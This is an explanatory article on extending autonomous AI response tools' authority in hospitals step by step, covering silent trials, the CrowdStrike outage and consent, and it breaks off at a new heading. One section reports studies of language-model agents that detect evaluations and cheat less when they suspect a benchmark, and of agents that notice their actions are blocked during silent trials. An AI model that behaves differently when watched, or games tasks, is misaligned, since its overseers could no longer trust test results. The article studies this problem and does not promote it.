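# Staged deployment of autonomous AI response in hospitals and other safety-critical settings

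## What autonomous response tools do, and why their authority is extended in steps

Hospitals run drug pumps, patient monitors, scanners and ventilation over computer networks, and use software to watch them. Most of this software only raises an alarm, and a person decides what to do. A response tool can also act on what it detects, for instance by disconnecting a suspect machine from the network, adjusting a dose or renewing a prescription. Some response tools take part in treatment. Others, such as those that control ventilation or pharmacy deliveries, are healthcare-adjacent, meaning that they do not treat patients but can disrupt care if they err. The law usually counts a dose-adjusting tool as a medical device and a network-security tool as ordinary software, though either can put a ward's working machine out of use.

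Operators usually give an autonomous response tool its authority in steps. The tool first only monitors, then acts with a person's approval, and later acts alone within limits. Engineers call this staged deployment, and its purpose is to find the tool's mistakes before they can do much harm. Critics respond that the delay also harms patients.

### The cycle and the four modes

A response tool repeats four steps. It collects readings from instruments, logs or network traffic. It compares those readings with rules or a statistical model to estimate whether something is wrong. It chooses a response from the available options, which always include doing nothing. Then it acts by sending a command.

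An autonomous response tool that protects a hospital network might record which devices exchange data, when, and how much. If a device starts contacting dozens of machines it has never contacted before, the cause could be malicious software spreading through the network or a technician's routine scan. The tool estimates the chance of a real infection, then logs the event, alerts the security desk, blocks one kind of traffic, or disconnects the device by sending an instruction to a network switch. The disconnected device could be an office printer or an infusion pump that is delivering a drug into a patient's vein.

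The four modes differ in how much of this cycle the tool completes without a person. In monitor-only mode, also called a silent trial or shadow deployment, the tool runs on live data but only records what it would have done. In approval mode, it proposes to cut the device off, and the device stays connected until a person accepts. In bounded automatic action, the tool cuts the device off and notifies people, who can reverse the action. It must stay within operating limits, a preset list of permitted actions and targets and of maximum amounts and rates. For example, the limits might let it cut off printers and office computers, at most five an hour, but not pumps. Full autonomy removes both the list and the expectation that someone reviews each action, so the tool may use any response it can technically carry out on any device it can reach.

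Engineers graded machine authority in steps long before hospitals had AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms remotely, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of automation that became the standard reference. In its commonly cited form, level 1 leaves everything to the person. From level 2 to level 4, the computer lists options, narrows them and finally recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a set time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

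Approval mode is level 5. Bounded automatic action is level 7, or level 6 if the tool counts down before it acts, and full autonomy is level 8 or above. Monitor-only mode has no place on the scale, because the tool does nearly all the work but has no influence on events. A later model, presented in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), handles this mode better by giving separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A monitor-only tool has a high level on the first three functions and none on the last.

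Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The experimenters made the automation fail several times. People gained most from automation that carried out the chosen action, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, operators who had no part in carrying out the action recovered worse. Results from thirty people at a simulator may not hold in a hospital, but they suggest that moving from approval to automatic action has a drawback even when the tool is good, because the staff who must take over when it breaks will be out of practice.

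### Two errors and what they cost

The network tool can wrongly cut off a healthy device, or it can leave an infected device connected by acting too late or not at all.

The harm from disconnecting a device from the network depends almost entirely on the device. If a printer is disconnected, staff can use another one. Many infusion pumps keep delivering at the programmed rate when they lose the network, but the ward may lose remote alarms and the link that carries new orders from the patient's record. A nurse who hasn't heard about the disconnection will go on relying on both.

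A missed infection is different, because an attacker who controls the printer can use it to reach everything else. When a successful attack forces a hospital onto its downtime procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disabled 50 National Health Service hospitals in the United Kingdom, although its makers had not aimed it at health care. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the damage at almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and £92 million in lost revenue. Most suspicious traffic does not lead to a successful attack like these, so the expected loss from ignoring one alert is far smaller.

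A little arithmetic shows how sure the tool should be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the infection is real. Let *D* be the cost of disconnecting the device, which the hospital pays whether or not the infection is real, and let *M* be the expected cost of leaving an infected device connected. Disconnecting is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > *D*, that is, when *p* > *D* / *M*.

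Suppose *M* is 100 in some common unit. If *D* is 2 for the printer, the tool should disconnect it at any probability above 2%. If *D* is 80 for the pump, the tool should be more than 80% sure. If the pump is delivering a drug that the patient cannot safely go without, *D* might be 150. No degree of certainty then justifies an immediate disconnection, and the right response is to send a nurse with another pump first. These numbers are invented, but the spread between them is realistic enough to explain why a single confidence setting for the whole network makes little sense. The tool identifies the pump by its network address, which alone does not show whether the pump is in a storeroom or at a bedside. The tool may therefore have a fair estimate of *p* and a very poor one of *D*, whereas the nurse on the ward can judge *D* much better than *p*.

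### The case for steps

Laboratory tests cannot establish how a tool will perform in a particular hospital. A tool tested on thousands of recorded attacks may still mistake a hospital's Tuesday backup for an attack, because the recordings did not include that backup. A silent trial can expose such a mistake before the tool acts on any device.

Extending authority in steps also limits the harm from early errors. If the tool misreads one model of pump while it is restricted to one ward and a handful of disconnections an hour, the error affects only that ward. This matters most when people cannot undo the effects of an action. A technician can reconnect a printer in a minute, but by the time someone reconnects a pump, a nurse may already have missed an alarm.

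Average performance is a poor guide to whether a system should have more authority. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that rare conditions can account for most of the harm in high-stakes operations, and that a system with more autonomy therefore needs more formal structure around it. The paper proposes widening a system's authority only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a control action fixed in advance and a named owner for escalation. It is a design argument and reports no hospital trial. But it does identify a weakness in careless staging, because a first month without incidents in one ward is little evidence about events that happen once in five years.

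The last consideration is that copies of the same software, given the same input, make the same mistake together, whereas two nurses usually make different mistakes at different times. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its systems on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail on a typical day, and their neighbours can take some of their patients. If the failures share a cause, the average is still ten a day, but no hospital fails on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day, when none can take another's patients.

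### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Something close to this happened on 19 July 2024. Falcon, a response tool from the US security company CrowdStrike, runs on individual computers and can block malicious software by itself. CrowdStrike updated it through two channels. It released new versions of the program in stages, first inside the company, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released smaller files, which describe suspicious behaviour for the program to look for, without these stages. CrowdStrike had built that second channel to protect customers quickly against new kinds of attack.

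CrowdStrike released a faulty file of the second kind at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that more than eight million devices crashed.

The defect was a small mismatch between the file, which contained a rule that compared 21 values, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the program had never tried to read a value there. The new rule required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), testing missed the defect because all twelve automated test cases also accepted anything in position 21, and the software that checked new files was written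 on the assumption that 21 values would be supplied. CrowdStrike says it sent the new releases straight to customers partly because four earlier releases of the same type had worked.

A trial on a few machines would very probably have caught the fault, since an affected computer crashed the next time Windows passed the program an event of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike's sixth finding is that every such file should be released in stages, first to a small "canary" group and then to wider rings of customers only after a period of observation, with a rollback if problems appear. The company also gave customers control over when and where they receive these files.

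Hospitals were among the customers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans that were already running to detect ransomware attacks on US hospitals that use Epic, a common electronic record system. About every three hours, the scans probed the hospitals' public internet addresses and record-exchange points and recorded which ones did not respond. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed disruptions right after the update. The scans found 128 record-exchange outages on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks.

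Four researchers then classified 1,098 affected services by hand. They counted 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and staff portals for health records. Another 169 were operational, such as staff rosters, and more than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Of the disruptions the address scans detected, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. Recovery was slow at some sites because the crash had prevented remote repair, so technicians had to visit each computer.

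Tully and colleagues scanned the hospitals' networks from outside. An address that stops responding suggests that clinicians have lost the system behind it, but a hospital may have had a workaround that no scan could detect, and the study did not measure harm to patients. The faulty file held configuration data, which CrowdStrike distinguishes from Falcon's AI models, and the failure was in the rollout, not in an AI's judgement about a threat. The episode is therefore strong evidence for staging a tool's spread from a few machines to many, but only indirect evidence for staging its authority from watching to acting. Hospitals need both kinds of staging, since a tool with a perfect record in approval mode can still receive a bad update.

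### The case against waiting

Delaying autonomous care can also harm patients. In November 2025 PHTI, a US institute that evaluates health technology, brought together health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies to discuss such care. One of the two test cases was software that prescribes for high blood pressure, a condition that about 120 million US adults have and only one in four of them has under control. Participants said it was fair to compare such software with the care patients get today, which for many is little or none. One of them warned that "setting unrealistic evidence bars risks denying care to the people who need it most". According to the meeting summary, deployment can start with lower-risk patients but should move quickly to those with the greatest need, although participants disagreed about which group should come first.

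The argument is serious, and it also applies to network security. If a real attack comes during a six-month silent trial, the tool will correctly record that it would have cut off the first infected machine, but the attack will go ahead. The blood-pressure case, however, rests partly on extrapolation, and several of the people in the room had products to sell. The randomised trials that PHTI cites tested software that assists a clinician or needs a clinician's approval. PHTI describes more autonomous prescribing as limited in practice or hypothetical, so it is unknown how much patients lose by waiting for it.

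Waiting for human approval can also make a fast response too late to help. Suppose the number of infected machines doubles every two minutes and the on-call analyst takes half an hour to approve a disconnection. In that time, fifteen doublings would turn one infected machine into more than 32,000, enough to cover the hospital's whole network. Disconnecting machines would then disrupt the hospital without protecting it. Real attacks vary greatly in speed, and many are slow enough for a person to intervene, so an operator has to compare how fast an attack spreads with how long approval takes before treating human approval as the safe choice.

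A tool may also stay in approval mode for years after its performance justifies more authority. PHTI reports that many health systems are uneasy about moving from some human involvement to little or none. It lists unclear legal liability, professional norms and payment rules among the obstacles, which better performance data will not remove. Approval can also become a formality. An analyst who has accepted four hundred correct proposals is unlikely to study the next one closely. If analysts approve proposals out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, the tool is in effect acting automatically after a delay and a recorded approval.

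Defenders of staging would need to show that the early stages catch faults that earlier testing missed, and that this prevents more harm than the delay causes. Critics would need to show that current care or network defence at the hospital in question is bad enough to justify the risk, and that the tool's errors are small, reversible and unlikely to happen everywhere at once. A monitor-only log could help both sides because it lists the healthy devices the tool would have cut off and the real infections it would have contained. An operator can use it to estimate how much harm the tool would have caused and prevented.

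Neither side seems likely to be right about every target. For printers, where a mistake does little harm and a technician can reverse it in a minute, months of human approval are hard to justify. For pumps in use, the critics' argument is much weaker. An operator can extend the tool's authority over one class of device while holding it back on another, and the hospital's own data can help settle how fast to go with each.

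### Few systems that act have reached routine use

Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, mapped how far care systems have moved from monitoring patients to acting. They searched three databases for work published from 2018 to 2026 on AI for remote patient monitoring, assisted living and care robots, and coded 93 systems for authority and maturity. On the authority scale, A0 systems sense, predict or relay data; A1 systems alert or recommend; A2 systems propose or prepare an action that a person must authorise or supervise; and A3 systems act without immediate confirmation, within set rules. The maturity scale runs from a design on paper (M0) through prototype (M1) and pilot (M2) to sustained use in real care (M3).

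Sixty-seven of the 93 systems only alerted or recommended. Twenty-two proposed or executed care actions, 14 of them at A2 and 8 at A3. None of those 22 had reached sustained deployment, and 15 had not reached a pilot with real users. Only four systems in the map were in sustained use, and all four leave the decision to people: symptom monitoring for cancer patients, telemonitoring for heart failure, home lung tests after a transplant, and wearable sensors in assisted living.

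Ragusa and colleagues call the pattern "descriptive and conceptual, not causal", and do not treat it as proof that either authority or caution keeps tools out of routine care. Four deployed systems are too few to support such a conclusion. If authority had no bearing on deployment and the four were picked at random from the 93, all four would fall outside the group of 22 about one time in three. Ragusa and colleagues find it plausible that systems that only advise mature more easily because a person remains the last check, while systems that act must also meet demands for oversight, override and audit. But the map is also consistent with other explanations. Acting systems may work less well, or they may be harder to fit into a clinic's routine.

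The map also does not cover network-security tools or, apparently, the best-known closed-loop devices, which measure the patient and adjust treatment without a person in between. Many people with diabetes use automated insulin pumps every day, but no such pump appears among the four deployed systems. The finding therefore holds only for published research on remote monitoring and care robots, and does not show whether machines that act can reach routine use.

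The systems in the map did not become steadily more autonomous as the technology improved. Systems at A2 or A3 made up 26% of those published in 2018–2020, 14% in 2021–2023 and 27% from 2024 on. Machine-learning prediction became more common between the first two periods, yet designers gave the systems no more authority. Designers choose how much authority to give a system, and several groups have tried to write rules for that choice.

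### A framework for earning authority

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes one such set of rules for clinical software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Under these rules, evidence from a system's own operation must justify each increase in its authority. At level 1, the system compares the output of a rule-based clinical program with the patient's circumstances and flags discrepancies. Once it has proved reliable, it may move to level 2, where it suggests wording, ranks cases by urgency and helps draft messages, all subject to human review. Level 3 requires convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour. It allows the system to act directly, but only in clearly defined uses and under continued supervision. There is no level for full autonomy, which the paper does not treat as the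 goal.

To decide when to extend a system's authority, they propose four measurements loosely based on instrument calibration. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Autonomy boundary compliance is the share of actions that stayed within the permitted limits. The override rate is the share of outputs that a human reviewer changed, and the review burden index is the average time a reviewer spends on a case. For the network tool, an operator could calculate all four from ordinary logs.

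The framework offers these measurements as a starting point for testing but sets no thresholds for adequate results. Some of the measurements are also ambiguous. A low override rate may mean that the tool is nearly always right, or that reviewers have stopped checking its proposals. Looking at review time as well helps somewhat, since three seconds a case is a warning sign, but only having someone else check the accepted proposals would settle the matter. The framework also describes how a tool's authority expands but gives no matching rule for withdrawing it when performance declines.

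Industry guidance has also begun to address AI autonomy. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announced a guide for US health organisations that covers AI systems capable of autonomous action. According to a summary by Paubox, a healthcare email company, the guide sorts systems into five levels of autonomy and describes the highest as still theoretical in clinical care. It also calls for humans to authorise consequential actions and for a way to shut a system off.

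The published scales do not match exactly, but they can be roughly compared with the four modes. The table adds a row for tools that can only alert or advise.

| Mode | Sheridan and Verplank | PHTI | Ragusa and colleagues | Zabolotnii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-only | none | none | none | none |
| Alert or advice only | 2–4 | 1 | A1 | 1 |
| Approval | 5 | 2 | A2 | 2 |
| Bounded automatic action | 6–7 | 3 | A3 | 3 |
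| Full autonomy | 8–10 | 4 | none | none |

None of the four scales has a separate level for a tool that generates a response from live data but withholds it. At their lowest working levels, staff see the tool's output and may act on it, so a wrong output can affect a patient.

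## Monitor-only operation: running the tool without letting it act

A silent trial is a planned period of monitor-only operation, after which people compare the tool's decisions with what turned out to be true. Hospitals have mostly run these trials on software that predicts or advises. The same method works for tools that act, but it leaves more questions about them unanswered.

### The steps of a silent trial

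Engineers first connect the tool to the live data it would use in service. A network tool needs the hospital's device list and traffic records from its switches. The safest way to stop the tool from acting is to give it no password for the switches. A "do not act" setting inside the tool is weaker protection, because a faulty update could change it.

Next, the engineers freeze the version. If the developer retrains the model or moves a threshold in the third week, the log covers two different tools, and there may be too few cases to judge either. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tracks versions during silent trials in pathology. Three institutions in New York and Munich used it to test a model that predicts from a microscope slide whether a tumour has a particular mutation. The software gives every prediction an identifier built from the slide, its location,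 and the model's name and version. If a later scan finds the same slide again, the software skips it unless the model's version has changed, in which case it treats the prediction as new.

The log records each proposed action with its time, the data behind it and the tool's confidence, and it should also include failures. When the pathology model crashes on a slide, STEP can write a standard entry for the failed run, so the slide stays in the count. Without such entries, a tool that drops the hardest cases would look better than it is. Tools that chain several programs together need a more detailed log. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which programs would have run, whether the data passed between them was complete, which safety checks were triggered, and how often the system disagreed with clinicians. The proposal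 is still a design on paper and has not been tried on patients.

The people who treat patients or run the network must not see the tool's output. If a nurse sees a warning, checks the patient early and prevents a collapse, the log will count a correct warning as a false alarm. A dashboard left open on the ward can cause the same error. Once staff see the output, the hospital is in practice testing an alerting tool rather than running a silent trial.

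Someone must then establish what was true, which is often the slowest step. In pathology, outside information such as a laboratory result may arrive long after the prediction, and STEP attaches it to the original run. For a network tool, an analyst has to inspect the devices that the tool would have disconnected and a random sample of those it would have left alone. Without that sample, infections that both the tool and the staff missed would go undetected. If the analyst receives the two groups mixed, without the tool's outputs, automation bias cannot affect the result.

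In the last step, the comparison, timing matters as much as accuracy. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) sorts a tool's signals by when they came. A signal before the patient's condition changed is a prediction, one after the change but before staff recognised it is an earlier detection, and one after that gives staff no lead. This distinction guards against models that pick up doctors' suspicions, for example from the tests they have ordered. Such a model can score well on old records yet give no useful warning before a doctor suspects anything.

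### Measurements that need live data

Testing a model on old records can give it information it would not have had in time. For example, a blood result stamped 08:00 may not have reached the database until 11:00. Campanella and colleagues list this among the reasons why tests on old records mislead, together with differences between a hospital's research data and its working systems. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and receives each result only when it becomes available. Engineers can count how often inputs were missing, how many cases the tool never received, and how much time passed between an event and the proposed response. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a useful count of how often the model receives data from patients of a kind it does not support.

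Live data also shows how many alarms to expect. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 devices and the network tool assesses each one every hour, making 120,000 assessments a day. If the tool is wrong about a healthy device once in a thousand times, it will propose about 120 unnecessary disconnections a day. A laboratory test in which half the examples are attacks would produce the same error rate but would not show this daily number.

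The log records the tool's confidence in each case, so the hospital can later calculate what would have happened at other thresholds, separately for printers and for pumps. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) includes choosing thresholds among the uses of a silent trial, along with testing whether the tool fits into the staff's work.

The log provides only partial evidence on that question about fit. It can show whether a proposal would have arrived in time to be used. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, learned the importance of this timing while developing AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes with a language model. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an early version gave its advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician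 had often explained the next steps and was reluctant to take them back.

A small trial can also miss delays. When Penda released the tool to half its clinicians, so many requests came at once that responses slowed sharply, a problem earlier testing had not revealed. Penda's engineers had to rewrite part of the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. A silent trial should therefore run at the load the operator expects in service.

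### The Toronto kidney trial

In 2020, a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed the complete failure of a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The condition resolves without treatment in some infants, but others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans for years and sometimes order painful tests that involve radiation. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), who describe the trial in *The silent trial*, wanted to spare children some of these tests by using ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed, meaning the child would eventually need surgery.

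The developers had 1,643 kidney observations from 294 children and held back a random fifth for testing. The model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on that fifth. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Because missing an obstructed kidney would be especially harmful, the team chose a threshold meant to catch 90% of them. The model caught 92% and correctly cleared 69% of the unobstructed kidneys.

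From August to December 2020, the clinic treated its patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the patients' scans. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model classified all 523 kidney observations as obstructed and was wrong about 387 of them.

The team looked for drift and found three changes. The children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The images also looked different, even though they had been prepared the same way. The researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. The file format had caused nearly all of the failure,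 and more testing on the original images would not have exposed the problem because they were all JPEGs.

The team had used the first trial to fix the model, so they needed new patients to test whether the fix worked. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 observations from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.91. The model identified 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others.

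Even with those figures, about four in five of the model's flags would have been false. Only 75 of the 711 observations were of obstructed kidneys, so the model would have flagged about 73 correctly and about 290 wrongly. A surgeon who responds to a flag by looking more closely can tolerate that error rate, but a tool that acted on every flag would usually be wrong.

Kwong and colleagues also checked for bias by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal area. The model caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any. The share of unobstructed kidneys it correctly cleared varied more. According to the paper's text, this share was above 50% in all groups, but the paper's table gives 48% for swelling on the left side. Some groups were also very small. The model caught all the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six, and a model that misses one in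 five would catch all six about a quarter of the time.

Besides accuracy, the team studied ease of use and families' views. Users without training got a prediction in under a minute, and 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor, and the team used such answers to decide what families needed to know. A deeper limitation is that the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon had operated on it, so the model was partly learning to predict surgeons' habits.

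*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a more recent trial with a less ambiguous outcome, length of stay. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services from January to June 2024. The model predicted at admission how long each child would stay, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. The researchers could later check each prediction against the discharge date, without relying on an expert's judgement. They also calculated results month by month, which can reveal a gradual decline in performance that a six-month average would hide.

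### Many trials and no agreed method

Few silent trials examine as much as the Toronto trial did. Tikhomirov and colleagues, in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), searched PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus for trials published from 2015 to 2025. A scoping review maps what researchers have done and does not pool their results. The search found 891 articles, of which 75 met the criteria. They came from 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues.

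Nearly all of the 75 trials reported technical measures such as AUROC and the share of alarms that were correct. Far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what was clinically true at the site, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. This is a serious gap because an accuracy figure depends on some record of the truth, and if nobody has checked that record against the patients, its errors carry over into the figure. The trials also reported less about how people would use the tools and whether staff and patients had a say in them.

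Practice varied widely, and the articles did not agree on what to call the method or why to use it. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov said that some trials chose measures that were not clinically useful and others did the bare minimum. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the review and the Toronto study, has called the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard". The review cannot show how often tools fail, because a hospital that quietly drops a bad model has little reason to publish.

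McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international project to write the missing guidance. It grew out of her work in Toronto from 2019. According to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), the project had a steering group of 30 and planned to review the literature and interview practitioners, survey experts to agree on recommendations, and produce materials for hospitals, developers and patients. The review by Tikhomirov and colleagues is part of the project.

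CANAIRI wants silent trials to examine staff behaviour, cost, law, ethics and environmental effects as well as accuracy, and it calls these broader trials "translational trials". In February 2026 there were still no formal guidelines, and McCradden said she would like silent trials to become mandatory for AI tools in medicine. If a regulator required them before anyone agreed on their minimum content, a hospital could comply by reporting one AUROC. CANAIRI describes silent testing in terms of predictions about patients, so a hospital's network or building engineers would have to adapt its advice to their own systems.

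### The action never happens

The methods in these trials suit predictive tools. A response tool is harder to evaluate because its actions would change the events it later observes. Nobody carries out those actions in a silent trial, so evaluators have to estimate their effects.

In monitor-only operation, only the tool's first proposal in each episode is easy to judge, because later proposals respond to a situation that the tool would already have changed. For example, a network tool might propose disconnecting an infected printer at 10:00. The printer stays connected, the infection spreads, and by 10:30 the tool has proposed disconnecting forty more machines. The log makes it look as if the tool would have crippled the hospital, when in live use the first disconnection might have been the only one. Similarly, a tool that adjusts insulin may propose a higher dose, then propose another increase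 because nobody gave the first and the patient's blood sugar stayed high. Adding up the proposed doses gives a total that the tool would never have delivered.

*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what people did to estimate the results of a different way of deciding. In its simplest form, the analyst keeps only the cases in which staff happened to do what the tool proposed. Let *y* be the outcome of such a case, *b* the probability that staff would take that action in that situation, and *n* the number of all cases, including those the analyst left out. The estimated average outcome under the tool is then

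(1 / *n*) × the sum of *y* / *b* over the cases kept.

If staff disconnect one kind of suspicious computer one time in ten, each disconnection counts ten times, because it represents itself and the nine similar computers that stayed connected. The method fails if staff never take the action, because *b* is then zero. For example, if no one has ever disconnected a pump in use, the records cannot show what would happen. The method also gives misleading results if staff acted for unrecorded reasons, such as a nurse's impression that a patient looked unwell.

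Silent operation also doesn't show how staff will respond to the tool. In Penda's study of AI Consult, half the clinicians saw the tool's alerts on screen, while for the other half it ran in shadow mode, logging the same alerts without showing them. The tool marks each problem green, yellow or red, and red means a safety-critical issue that the clinician must acknowledge. After a month, visits by clinicians who could see the alerts were only slightly less likely to end with a red alert unresolved. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so clinicians were often ignoring good advice, which a silent trial alone would not have revealed.

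Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and they resolved many more alerts. Over the whole study, independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the alerts. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and helped analyse it. The clinicians also changed their habits, and the share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Activating a tool can thus change the data it receives and make results from the silent period out of date. A hospital can still measure the tool's effect directly by running it live for one group and silently for another, as Penda did.

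A monitor-only trial may also miss rare events. If a certain kind of attack hits a hospital once every five years on average, a six-month trial has about a one in ten chance of including it. Engineers can replay a recorded attack, but the tool's response to a replay is again laboratory evidence.

### Agents that may notice the trial

An ordinary statistical model has no way to detect whether anyone will use its output, but an agent built on a language model may conclude that it is in a test from the instructions, files and command results it reads. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often write that a situation looks like an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reports a broader problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), where tests before release indicate that several of the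 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

It is less clear whether agents behave differently when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure had a large effect. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

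A quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic, gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that the model cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, cheating fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

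A silent trial is harder for an agent to detect than a purpose-built test because the data and surroundings are real, but blocked commands may still reveal it. If an agent orders a switch to disconnect a computer and then sees the computer still sending traffic, it has evidence that its actions have no effect. A false confirmation from the switch would hide this only briefly, because the traffic would contradict it. Engineers can reduce the problem by having the agent submit proposals to a separate program in both silent and live use, so that the two look alike until the first action should have taken effect.

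### What a pass justifies

A silent trial can be decisive when the tool fails, as it was in Toronto, but a pass is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what effects the tool will have or how staff will react to it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* leaves the question of benefit to a separate comparative study. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* reports a model that predicted kidney injury well in intensive care, and it also calls for trials of whether care guided by the model improves outcomes. Xu and colleagues state that success in silent operation does not by itself justify activation, and they ask for acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to reverse the change.

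*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts the silent trial third of six stages for drug-treatment tools, followed by a study of how clinicians use the tool and a randomised trial before routine use. This sequence is reasonable for heart drugs but excessive for a tool that disconnects printers. A network tool that passes its silent trial on printers is ready for a short period in approval mode, during which the hospital can observe the effects of real disconnections.

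### Consent, and danger that only the tool has detected

Hospitals often run silent trials without asking each patient for consent. The Toronto hospital did not require written consent from parents. In Nairobi, the ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form because the study did not change patients' care. The study still excluded about 22% of eligible visits because the patients had not agreed to that form. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, which was not presented as a silent trial, lists a US ethics board's typical grounds for a waiver: the research posed minimal risk, was impractical without the waiver, and would not harm patients' rights or welfare.

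*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that disclosure should depend on how much the AI matters to the patient, without requiring a signed form for every background program. It also recommends telling patients when a hospital uses their data beyond ordinary care, which a silent trial may well do. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reports that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. That preference does not strictly apply to a silent tool, which plays no part in their care, but a public notice would take little effort and would spare patients from learning about the trial afterwards.

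Even with consent, researchers must decide what to do when a silent tool flags a patient as in danger. A researcher who reads a credible warning and keeps quiet is putting clean data before the patient's safety. But during a silent trial, nobody yet knows whether the warnings are credible. If the Toronto researchers had been required to pass on every warning in the first trial, they would have sent the surgeons 387 false ones.

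*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment complicates informed consent and equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which course is better for the patient. Withholding the tool's output is easy to defend at the start of a trial, when that uncertainty exists, but becomes harder to defend as good results accumulate. Leaving the log unopened until the end does not remove the problem, because the hospital has then chosen not to see those results.

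A workable rule is to name a clinician outside the trial who receives only warnings of immediate danger, examines the patient's record and acts on what it shows. The researchers mark those cases and analyse them separately. They lose a few data points, but the clinician, not the untested tool, still makes every decision. The choice is easier for a computer network, because checking a computer takes minutes and harms no one. An analyst who finds signs of ransomware in the log should therefore tell the security desk at once. The trial also needs an end date, so that a hospital with good results has to decide whether to keep withholding them.

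## Validation at the site where the tool will run

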